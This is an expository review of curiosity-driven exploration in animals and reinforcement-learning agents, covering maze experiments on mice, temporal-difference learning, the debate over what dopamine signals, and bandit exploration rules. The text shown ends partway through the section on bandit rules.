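# Curiosity and exploration in brains and in artificial agents

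## Reward, value and exploration

Curiosity is the desire to find things out, including things with no obvious use. Exploration is the behaviour that goes with it, such as looking, trying things and wandering off. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study both but have not settled on a definition. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues review the field in *Curiosity-driven exploration* (2023) and see growing agreement only that curious behaviour seeks or responds to information and does not aim at finishing a task.

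Much of this research shares the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An *agent* is anything that observes, acts and faces the consequences: a person, a rat, a robot, a program. The founders of the field drew on experiments on animal learning, and neuroscientists later adopted their ideas, most famously to describe neurons that release dopamine. So a neuroscientist who thinks the brain rewards itself for learning and an engineer whose program does exactly that may use nearly the same equation. Judging how much that resemblance means requires some technical concepts.

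### A mouse in an unfamiliar maze

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice, one at a time, a night's access to a dark maze next to their cage. The entrance corridor led to a T-junction, each arm led to another, and so on through six levels, for a total of 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end had a water port that released a drop when the mouse poked it and then shut off for 90 seconds. Ten of the mice were mildly thirsty; ten others had water in the cage and got none in the maze. The researchers did not train the mice and left them undisturbed for seven hours.

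In reinforcement learning, the mouse's *state* is its situation, simplified here to the junction or dead end where it stands. A fuller description would include how thirsty it is and whether the port has shut off. Its *actions* at a junction are the three corridors it can take, including the one it came from. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reward* is a number the mouse receives after every step, for example 1 for a drop of water and 0 for anything else.

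Since most steps earn nothing, a sensible agent has to care about later rewards. The usual way is to add them up with a discount:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The *discounted value* of a state is the expected size of this sum. With γ = 0.9, the correct turn at the last junction before the port is worth 1, and the correct turn at the first junction, six steps from the water, is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. A mouse with accurate Q-values could reach the water without a map by taking the highest-valued corridor at each junction.

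The mouse starts without those values and has to estimate them. The *temporal-difference update* does this one step at a time, correcting each guess with the guess that follows it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new state is s′, "max" takes the value of the best action there, and α is a learning rate. The bracket holds the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted reward it now expects, minus what it expected before. Suppose the mouse is at the second-to-last junction, where it values a right turn at 0.2. It turns right, finds no water, and reaches the last junction, where its best action has a value of 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. With α = 0.5, the value of that right turn rises from 0.2 to 0.46, even though the mouse found no water, because the last junction was better than it had predicted.

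Values still have to become choices. A common rule is *softmax*, which makes better actions likelier without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ, the "temperature", sets how variable the choices are. If left, right and back have values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, a temperature of 0.3 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of left rises to 95%. At a very high temperature, the mouse chooses almost at random.

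### How the best-known option becomes a trap

With the temperature set to zero, an agent always takes the best-known option and may never find a better one. Suppose the far half of the maze has a second port that gives three drops at a time. A mouse that finds the ordinary port first will assign a positive value to the corridors leading there and zero to the rest. If it always chooses the corridor with the highest value, it never visits the other half, and more experience will not help because it all comes from the half the mouse already knows.

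A learner that always takes the option with the best results so far may never retry a good option that happened to give a low reward the first time. In a standard simulation with 2,000 random problems of ten options each, this learner finds the best option in only about a third of the problems. A learner that picks at random one time in ten starts slightly slower but ends up doing much better.

Random choices help an agent much less when rewards are sparse, meaning that they come only after many correct steps. Before the mouse has found any water, all its Q-values are zero, so its prediction errors are zero too and it has nothing to learn from. Softmax then gives every corridor the same probability. An agent moving this way needs about 1,290 steps on average to get from the first junction of the 63-junction maze to a given dead end. If the maze were twelve levels deep instead of six, the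 average would be about 180,000.

Real animals do better than that. All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. At their typical rate of about 2,000 decisions an hour, the slowest had made about 1,100. People can do much better still. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that, in multistep tasks with sparse rewards, people have reached the rewarding states up to a hundred times faster than programs that search randomly.

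### Rewards an agent gives itself

One remedy is to pay the agent for exploring. *Extrinsic reward* comes from the task or the body's needs: water, money, points. *Intrinsic reward* is a signal that the agent computes from its own experience and treats as a reward, whatever the task pays. Most curious algorithms maximise a weighted sum of the two:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

The proposed drives differ in how they define r_int. It may measure how rarely the agent has met a situation, how wrong its prediction was, or how much it has just learned. The rest of the learning algorithm can stay the same. If reaching a dead end for the first time gives r_int = 1, and β = 0.1, the mouse receives a reward of 0.1 on arrival. The temporal-difference update passes that value back along the corridors as it would for water, so the mouse can start learning before it first finds water.

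The weight β has to be chosen carefully. At β = 2, a new dead end is worth more than a drink, so a thirsty animal with this weighting could pass up the port as long as anything new remained within reach. Intrinsic rewards also tend to shrink as the agent learns, so the Q-values it is trying to estimate keep changing.

The mice with water in their cages look like a natural example of intrinsic reward. They spent 44% of the night in the maze, compared with 47% for the thirsty mice, and kept exploring it throughout. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same patterns of exploration in both groups. Curiosity is probably only part of the explanation, since mice are burrowing animals. These mice also groomed and napped in the tunnels, and some fled into them when a researcher lifted the cage lid.

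Extrinsic and intrinsic reward are harder to separate in an animal than in a program. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the "agent" in the equations corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward. The reward signal for water comes from elsewhere in the same nervous system, so in that sense every reward signal is internal. Barto instead proposes a continuum. Drinking counts as extrinsic because it directly affects survival and reproduction, while play and exploration contribute less directly and less certainly. In support, Barto cites simulations in which a search over possible reward functions could favour ones that also rewarded behaviour like exploration, because agents with those functions were fitter than agents that valued only basic needs. In a program, the distinction is mostly about where each reward comes from,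 since the task supplies r_ext and the designer adds r_int.

### What the agent does not know

So far the mouse has stored only values. It could also learn a *world model*, an estimate of what will follow each action in each situation. For example, it could learn that turning left at one junction leads to another and that poking the port gives water. An agent that learns by the one-step update alone changes the value of only the final turn after the first drop of water. If it then runs straight to the port every time, the value of the correct turn at the first junction does not change until the sixth run. An agent with a world model can work backwards from the port after the first drink and update the values along the whole route without taking another step.

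At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed sudden jumps of roughly this kind. After about 35 minutes in the maze, one of them began making long, direct trips to the port from distant corridors five times as often as before. The mice might have been planning with a newly completed model, but their behaviour alone is not enough to tell.

World models go out of date. If someone opens a shortcut, an agent that plans by its old model will keep to the old route because that model does not include the shortcut. The agent needs a reason to check for changes. Barto warns against confusing two roles for surprise. Many learning systems use a failed prediction to correct themselves, which involves no motivation. Curiosity begins when the prospect of such a correction influences what the agent does next.

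Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Reducible uncertainty* (epistemic) can be removed by more observation. *Irreducible uncertainty* (aleatoric) is randomness that remains however much one observes. Suppose a port gives water at random on half of all pokes. The standard error of the mouse's estimate of that one-half is about 0.25 after four pokes and about 0.05 after a hundred. By then the mouse knows the odds well, but it still can't predict the next poke better than chance.

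An agent may find it hard to tell reducible uncertainty from irreducible uncertainty. The real port gave a drop of water and then shut off for 90 seconds. Water would seem to come and go at random to a mouse that does not track time, but the port is almost perfectly predictable to one that does. Uncertainty that looks irreducible may only be beyond the agent's current model, which is a problem for any curiosity driven by prediction errors.

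### From Berlyne to curious programs

According to Clark Hull's theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, all motivation came from bodily deficits such as hunger, or from things an animal had learned to associate with relieving them. Exploration did not fit this theory well. Barto describes hungry rats that preferred exploring to eating, rats that crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that such behaviour is rewarding in its own right. In 1954 he distinguished perceptual curiosity, the arousal and inspection that new stimuli provoke in all animals, from epistemic curiosity, a desire for knowledge supposedly found only in humans. Modirshanechi and colleagues think the boundary between the two is blurry. Berlyne's later list of causes, which includes novelty, surprise and complexity,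 has lasted better, as has the idea that moderate amounts of them are the most pleasing.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) defines curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of how the environment reacts. An earlier design of his had rewarded the agent wherever its world model predicted badly. Such an agent would keep returning to whatever is inherently random, where its predictions never improve. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. The new design instead rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions and added that signal to any external reward, which is the sum above with β = 1. In a simulated world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The world was small and random search is a weak baseline, but the experiment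 did show a program focusing its exploration where there was something to learn.

The two lines of work met in the 2000s. Barto, Satinder Singh and colleagues brought the psychologists' ideas into reinforcement learning in 2004 and 2005, with agents that built up reusable skills. By 2007 the area was large enough for Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan to survey it, and researchers already disagreed about what curiosity is for. Schmidhuber holds that it exists to improve prediction, while Barto thinks control came first and prediction is useful only if it helps an agent act.

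### Three grades of likeness

The claim that a brain explores like a curious algorithm can mean three things, listed here from weakest to strongest. *Same problem* means that both face the same task, as when a mouse and a maze-running program both have to find water in an unfamiliar place. *Same signal* means that the brain computes the same quantity as the algorithm, such as a measure of novelty that falls as a place becomes familiar. *Same mechanism* means that the brain also computes this quantity in the same way. A program that tallies visits to each junction and a neuron whose response weakens with repetition could both produce a signal that falls with every visit, but they would do so by different mechanisms.

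Good exploration by itself establishes only the weakest claim. Rosenberg and colleagues could explain most of how their mice searched a maze with local turning rules, which require no overall memory of the places visited. A program with a novelty bonus might cover the same maze just as well, but that wouldn't show that the mouse computes novelty.

These grades closely resemble the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed with Tomaso Poggio. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (2017) describes the computational level as what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level as how it solves it, and the implementational level as the physical parts that do this. "Same problem" is a claim at the computational level. The other two grades belong to the algorithmic level, one concerning a quantity in the procedure and the other the procedure itself, though a strict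 claim of "same mechanism" also covers neurons and synapses. *Computational Psychiatry* (2015) notes that physiology could implement any given algorithm in many ways. Finding the signal therefore does not establish the mechanism. The levels do constrain each other, though. Some calculations, such as integrals over many dimensions, may be too laborious for neurons, in which case the brain has to approximate.

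To show that the comparison helps people build agents, we would need an agent that explores better because of something its designers learned from a brain. Showing how closely the mechanisms match is not enough, because a loose analogy can suggest a good algorithm, as Berlyne's psychology did, and an exact match can be useless to an engineer who already has the algorithm or whose hardware lacks the limits that made the brain's shortcut necessary.

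## What it means to model the brain as a learning system

The statement that the brain is a learning system can mean three things. The weakest claim is that experience changes the brain in ways that improve later behaviour, which nobody disputes. A stronger claim is that the terms engineers use for artificial neural networks describe this learning well. The strongest is that part of the brain runs something like reinforcement learning and corrects its expectations with a reward prediction error. Comparisons between curious animals and curious programs usually depend on the strongest claim, because a reward that the brain gives itself for exploring can only work if some part of the brain learns from reward.

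### Objective, learning rule and architecture

In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists explain brain areas in the terms engineers use for artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Its designers choose an *objective*, the quantity that training should raise or lower, such as the number of photographs the network mislabels. They also choose a *learning rule*, which determines how each weight changes after a mistake, and an *architecture*, which determines which units can influence which others. Training then sets the weights, so nobody decides what a particular unit will respond to. To explain a brain area in the same way, neuroscientists would look for an objective, a learning rule and an architecture that would together produce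 the responses they record.

The mouse with Q-values fits this scheme. Its objective is discounted reward, its learning rule is the temporal-difference update, and its architecture is a table with one entry for each corridor at each junction. A real brain probably has more than one objective. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, suggested that brains optimise many objectives, which differ between areas and change as the animal develops. One area could then learn to predict sensory input while another learned to get food.

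The scheme is easy to apply too loosely, because almost any behaviour maximises something. Naming an objective explains little unless it rules some behaviour out. A good fit to neural recordings is not enough to identify the brain's objective either. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different objectives and architectures predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well.

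### The dopamine signal

The main evidence that brains do something like reinforcement learning comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of them send fibres to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps animals select actions and learn which ones lead to reward. In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from these neurons in monkeys with the error term in temporal-difference learning.

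The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes the basic experiment, in which a monkey got juice shortly after a light came on. At first, the monkey's dopamine neurons fired a burst in response to the juice but not the light. After training, they fired in response to the light, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come.

A small calculation shows why a temporal-difference learner does the same. Divide the trial into the light, a pause and the juice, and let the juice be worth 1. Set γ to 1 and the learning rate to 0.5, and start with all values at zero. The prediction errors are then:

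| Trial | When the light comes on | During the pause | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, only the juice is unexpected, and the resulting error raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, moving from the light to the pause therefore produces an error of 0.5, which raises the value of the light. The errors on each rewarded trial add up to 1, the value of the juice, but training shifts them towards the earliest reliable sign of juice. The light continues to produce an error because nothing predicts when it will come on. When the juice fails to arrive, the learner gets 0 where it expected 1.

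The dip is the most telling result because a drop at the moment the juice was due requires a stored expectation. Neurons that only registered juice would have nothing to respond to when it failed to come, and neurons that flagged anything important might fire more. The algorithm also predated the comparison, and a program using it had learned to play backgammon in 1992. So Schultz, Dayan and Montague had good evidence that the neurons carried the same signal as the algorithm, as the previous section described.

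To show that the brain learns from this signal, researchers have to change it. Psychologists had established that prediction errors drive learning well before anyone linked them to dopamine, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. In an effect called blocking, a rat that already knows one cue means sugar learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because it already expects the sugar. In *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

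What the animals learned is less certain. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers again activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. The rats linked each cue to whatever came next, even another cue with no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. An agent that learns such links is updating its world model, whereas the temporal-difference update changes only stored values.

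Rats can also use expected reward in a way that the simple update does not cover. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, gave rats two ports to choose between. Each led, 80% of the time, to a different second port, where the chance of water was either 80% or 20% and switched without warning. Like planners, the rats learned how good the second ports were and used the odds to work out which first port to choose. Adding simpler strategies without a world model to a planning model did not improve its fit to the rats' behaviour. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked the values the rats were learning much more closely than the values they were choosing between. Silencing this area changed the rats' behaviour in the same way that removing expected reward from the learning step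 changed the model's. The rats were comparing outcomes with expectations as part of planning.

### A spread of predictions

An ordinary temporal-difference learner stores an average, so it assigns the same value to a port that gives one drop on half of all pokes and a port that gives half a drop every time. By 2017, engineers had found that programs often play video games better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards. One way to do this is to use many predictors, each with one learning rate for good surprises, α⁺, and another for bad ones, α⁻.

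Each predictor settles where its upward and downward corrections balance. For the port that gives one drop half the time, that point is α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). An "optimistic" predictor whose α⁺ is three times its α⁻ settles at 0.75, a pessimistic one with the reverse ratio at 0.25, and a balanced one at 0.5. At the port that always gives half a drop, all of them settle at 0.5. The spread of the predictions therefore distinguishes an uncertain reward from a certain one.

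Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this spread in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020) by reanalysing recordings from mice that had received one of seven amounts of water at random. Different dopamine neurons switched from a dip to a burst at different amounts, and the differences were consistent between separate halves of the data. If every neuron had compared the water with the same average, they should all have switched at about the same amount. Neurons that needed more water before they fired a burst also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as optimistic predictors should. The researchers could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

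A brain with such a code would represent how variable a reward is, which is irreducible uncertainty, but it could not work out from this alone how much it could learn from another poke. An agent that explored where rewards vary most would face the noisy-TV problem.

### Dopamine as a sign of causes, or as a learning rate

Dopamine neurons also differ in ways unrelated to optimism. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton University, expected the error account to explain recordings from mice steering through a virtual maze. The Transmitter reports that it did not, because some neurons responded to sights and others to movement. Other laboratories have found dopamine neurons that respond to threats, or most strongly to novelty. Daw and colleagues now suggest that each neuron calculates an error from its own small share of the brain's information. *Dopamine encodes deep network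 teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) offers some support for a similar idea. In one part of the striatum, dopamine matched an error that subtracted only the reward predicted by the current stimulus, not the reward the animal expected without a stimulus.

Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, wants to replace the error account instead of repairing it. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), learns backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which cues came before it, and dopamine marks the event as worth this search for causes. The animal then converts what it remembers into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

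P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward)/P(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets ten drops of water, each after a tone. The backward probability, which is the chance that a tone came before a given reward, is 1. Rewards are a tenth as common as tones, so the forecast, which is the chance that a reward will follow a given tone, is 1 × 10/100, or 10%.

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues from the group tested the model in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). It predicted dopamine release better than the classic error model in all 11 of their experiments. In one, mice got sugar at unpredictable times with no cue, and their dopamine response to it grew. The classic model predicts that the response should shrink, because the sugar becomes less surprising as the mice come to expect it in that place.

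Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, proposed that dopamine acts like the learning rate α in the temporal-difference update, rather than the error that α multiplies. In their account, dopamine determines how much the animal learns from a trial, and some other signal determines in which direction. Their model also adjusts the animal's policy directly, without first estimating values. In the experiment, thirsty mice heard a tone and got sweetened water a second after it ended. The error in the model was how quickly the mouse collected the water compared with what it expected.

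The decisive experiment used light to activate dopamine neurons as the water arrived, which roughly doubled their natural response. Five mice got this boost only on trials when they had licked in anticipation, and six others only when they had not. If dopamine strengthens whatever the animal has just done, the first group should have ended up licking more than the second. If dopamine sets the learning rate, the first group should have licked less. According to the model, a mouse that licks early usually has high expectations and tends to do slightly worse than it expected, while a mouse that has not licked tends to do better than it expected. Learning more from the disappointments should discourage licking. The first group did end up licking less than the second.

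Stimulation several times stronger than the natural response had the conventional effect and increased licking. Coddington and colleagues describe that strength as common in the field. Some of the evidence that dopamine acts as a reward may therefore come from unnaturally large doses. But the groups were small, and the model needed an extra assumption to explain the effect of the large doses.

Dopamine's role in curiosity depends on what it does in learning. If it signals a reward prediction error, a burst of dopamine in response to something novel could make novelty worth seeking. If it sets the learning rate, the same burst could help the animal remember the novel thing without making it more attractive.

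### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the error account have replied partly by adjusting it. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told The Transmitter that his group reran the 2022 tests and could explain most of the results with error models. He thought Namboodiri's group had refuted one version of the theory but not the others. Namboodiri thought this a fair point but replied that researchers cannot use a different algorithm for each paper, and that a flexible enough theory can fit anything. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri's side accepts that simple extensions of the theory explain some awkward findings but argues that other findings contradict it more deeply.

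The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* notes that in artificial intelligence, variants of temporal-difference learning have beaten people at complex tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that backward learning is the better algorithm. This is a fair answer to a claim about algorithms, but it isn't evidence that dopamine neurons use temporal-difference learning.

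New experiments have helped both sides. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues taught mice that an odour meant water and then added extra water. When the extra drops came unannounced, the mice licked less at the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second odour announced the extra drops, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. In both cases a smaller share of the water drops followed the first odour, so the difference is hard to explain with ANCCR. A temporal-difference model can explain it if the mouse has suitable expectations about the time between trials. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result as reaffirming the error account. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, drew a similar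 conclusion from another study, which separated prediction errors from changes in how valuable the reward seems.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) investigated the mechanism by training mice with an odour followed by stimulation of dopamine fibres in the striatum, matched in strength to a drop of water. The mice developed a dopamine response to the odour and a dip when the stimulation did not come. These responses were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Coddington and colleagues had found no response to a cue after five days of reward-sized stimulation in the midbrain.

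The stronger result came from untrained mice. Campbell and colleagues stimulated a class of striatal neurons that normally increase their activity when a cue predicts reward. Dopamine jumped when the stimulation began and dipped when it ended. It rose slightly while the stimulation gradually strengthened. When the stimulation started strong and gradually weakened, dopamine jumped at the start and then stayed low. If V is the activity of the striatal neurons, the dopamine response was close to

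rate of change of V + ln(γ) × V

which is the temporal-difference error in continuous time, when no reward is arriving. Because γ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and steady input should hold dopamine slightly below its baseline. It did, and a pure rate of change fitted the data worse. The best estimate of γ was 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away would count for about half. The researchers also silenced this part of the striatum in mice that were working for real water. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to predicted water, as if the prediction no longer reached them.

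That is the best evidence so far that the mechanism is the same, as well as the signal. Namboodiri said in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that the evidence does not entirely rule out ANCCR, which also compares the present state with the previous one. Kauê Costa, a psychologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wanted evidence that the stimulation changes what mice choose, since the study had measured only their facial movements.

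Namboodiri's group found a pattern that standard prediction-error models did not predict. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone meant sugar. The mice needed 94 trials to learn this when trials were a minute apart, but only about nine when they were ten minutes apart. Total learning time stayed the same for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, so the extra trials at shorter gaps did not speed up learning. The pattern did not hold when trials were an hour apart, where mice took 3.6 trials instead of the expected 1.3.

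ANCCR implies this rule because it updates its memory only when a reward arrives, so rarer rewards must each count for more to cover the same stretch of the past. It also predicts that withholding half the rewards will halve the number needed to learn. Mice on that schedule learned after 45 rewards, close to the predicted 44. A temporal-difference model with the same learning-rate rule added by hand matched the behaviour fairly well, though it still needed more total time when trials were further apart. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about when reward will come. But Burke and colleagues argue that theories of this kind, in their usual form, would not predict faster learning per reward when half the rewards are missing.

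The group also tested ANCCR on forgetting, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). Mice first learned that two tones, A and B, each meant a 50% chance of sugar. Some mice then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking at it. They relearned A within a few trials once the sugar returned, so the memory had survived. Other mice heard unrewarded A mixed with rewarded B. They relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. According to ANCCR, each drop of sugar that arrived without A weakened the memory that A comes before sugar. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons as sugar arrived after B, the memory of A survived.

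Error models can explain some of this by assuming that the animal stores separate memories for different hidden contexts. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave a third group several days of unrewarded A alone before rewarding B. The hidden-context models predict that rewarding B at that point should leave the memory of A intact, but these mice also relearned A slowly. Slow relearning is only indirect evidence of erasure, but the theories made opposite predictions and the result matched the backward theory's.

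Findings conflict on whether licking, the usual measure of what a mouse has learned, also depends on dopamine at that moment. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) reports that licking at a cue follows the momentary dopamine response more closely than it follows the cue's learned value. Yet Coddington and colleagues had earlier boosted the dopamine response to a familiar tone on random trials and seen no change in licking.

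As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that at least one dopamine circuit calculates something very close to a temporal-difference error, but much less reason to think that this is all dopamine does. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory found the circuit, told Mesa that reward learning also relies on other mechanisms.

### What animals know without learning

A different objection is that learning gets too much credit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), noting that some animals become competent too early to have learned their skills by trial and error. A foal walks within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without being taught.

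Zador then compares the experience animals get with the experience artificial networks need. A network might train on ten million labelled pictures, and a child would have to ask a question every second for months to get as many labels. Children could learn from unlabelled experience instead, but that would not explain abilities that are present almost from birth. Zador concludes that much of an animal's competence comes from wiring that its genes specify.

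The genome is too small to list a brain's wiring connection by connection. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and identifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. The full list would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome holds about 6 × 10⁹. So the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit a genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours general-purpose circuits over specialised ones. The lesson for engineers is to look for good initial wiring as well as good learning rules.

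The usual reply is that evolution is itself a kind of learning, which tries out variations and stores what works in the genome. On this view, training an artificial network from scratch corresponds to evolution and a lifetime of learning combined, so comparing it with a child's experience alone would be unfair. Zador accepts much of this and describes evolution as an outer loop around the learning that each animal does. But natural selection gets roughly one result per lifetime, in surviving offspring, and that result doesn't show which neural connections were responsible, whereas a dopamine neuron can signal several errors in a few seconds. Calling both processes learning also does not explain how much of a particular skill came from each.

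Exploration is probably partly innate and partly learned. The turning rules that explain most of how mice search a maze could be innate, and the simulations Barto cites suggest that a preference for new places could be too. Even the mechanisms of learning seem to be partly innate, since Campbell and colleagues found that the circuit they studied calculated errors in mice they had not trained.

### Learning without changing the connections

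The learning rules so far all change something lasting, such as a stored value or the strength of a connection. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that the front of the brain also learns in a faster way. Their model is a recurrent network, meaning that its activity at each step feeds into the next:

h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t))

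h is the pattern of activity, x contains the agent's observation, last action and last reward, and W and U are the weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a dopamine-like prediction error, adjusts the weights slowly over many related tasks. The researchers then freeze the weights.

Suppose each task is a new pair of ports, and the port that gives more reward varies from pair to pair. A network with frozen weights can still try both ports and settle on the better one, because each reward changes the network's activity, h, which influences the next choice. In effect, slow learning has produced weights that carry out a second learning procedure in the network's activity. This is *meta-reinforcement learning*, or learning how to learn from reward. Language models do something comparable when they learn a new task from examples in a prompt.

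The model accounts for an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, for a few trials before a new pair appeared. After hundreds of pairs, they needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose. The network learned to do the same. In a two-step task much like the one Miller and colleagues gave their rats, it also behaved as if it were planning, although the rule used to train it involved no planning.

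Wang and colleagues relied mainly on simulations and existing data. Connections in a real brain can change quickly, so fast learning alone does not show that the learning happens through neural activity rather than through changes in connections. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested this in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). Their mice chose between two options whose chances of reward kept changing, and got better at it over many sessions. Blocking one kind of connection change in the orbitofrontal cortex prevented this improvement, but it did not stop expert mice from adjusting their choices from trial to trial. Silencing the area did impair those adjustments. Both results match the theory's predictions, though other kinds of rapid connection change remain possible. People may also learn at two speeds. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*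 (2026), Simoens, Braem and colleagues found that people adjust how fast they learn on both a fast and a slow time scale, and that part of the orbitofrontal cortex may represent the slow one.

A network trained in this way can explore without any intrinsic reward. If checking the other port led to reward often enough during training, the network will still check it once its weights are frozen. An observer could mistake this for curiosity, but the behavior depends on the training tasks and may be useless in an environment where the rewards from exploring are different.

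### What such models are good for

A model of the brain can be useful by predicting something that nobody has looked for. For example, distributional learning, which engineers had built for their own purposes, led Dabney and colleagues to a pattern in recordings that others had already made. The prediction that mice would need half as many rewards to learn a cue when half the rewards were missing is another good example, because it contradicts the common-sense view that a less reliable cue is harder to learn.

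Researchers can also use a model to find ways to change behaviour. Without a theory of backward learning, they would have little reason to try erasing a memory by giving rewards without the cue. If this works in people, it might help with addiction or trauma, where old associations often return after treatment. Interventions also test models more strictly than recordings do. Several accounts of dopamine fit the same recorded bursts and dips, but they led to different predictions about whether extra dopamine after a lick would increase or decrease licking.

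Engineers care about getting better algorithms, and dopamine research has produced few clear examples. Engineers had temporal-difference learning before anyone compared it with dopamine neurons, and distributional learning before Dabney and colleagues found signs of it in mice. Simulations by Coddington and colleagues come closer to a clear example. A simulated mouse whose dopamine-like signal set the learning rate collected water faster than versions that used the signal as an error or kept the learning rate fixed. But the task was just to lick a spout, and the researchers had partly borrowed the idea from machine learning, where adaptive learning rates were already standard.

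## Random and directed exploration in people and algorithms

Researchers who compare exploration in people and programs usually start with a *bandit problem*, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the option it picks. Its only decision is whether to take the option that has paid best so far or find out more about another. In most versions of the problem, the best possible strategy takes too much computation to work out, so both people and programs use shortcuts.

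### Four rules for one choice

Suppose option A has given one point on 12 of 20 tries and option B on 2 of 4. A has the better average, 0.6 against 0.5, but four tries are too few to estimate B's average well.

*Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the option with the best average, but with a small probability ε it picks another at random. With ε = 0.1, it picks B 10% of the time, and would do so even if B had never paid.

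*Softmax*, the rule from the maze example, uses the size of the gap between the averages. It is also a common way to choose a language model's next word. With a temperature of 0.2, or an "inverse temperature" of 5, softmax picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(5 × 0.1)), or about 38%. It does not use the number of times the agent has tried each option.

*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty to each average and take the highest total. In the version called UCB1, the score of an option is

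average payout + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. A scores 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 and B scores 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, so UCB1 picks B. If B then failed four times in a row, its score would drop just below 1.17. A's score would meanwhile have crept up to about 1.18, because N had grown, and UCB1 would go back to A. Nothing in this rule is random.

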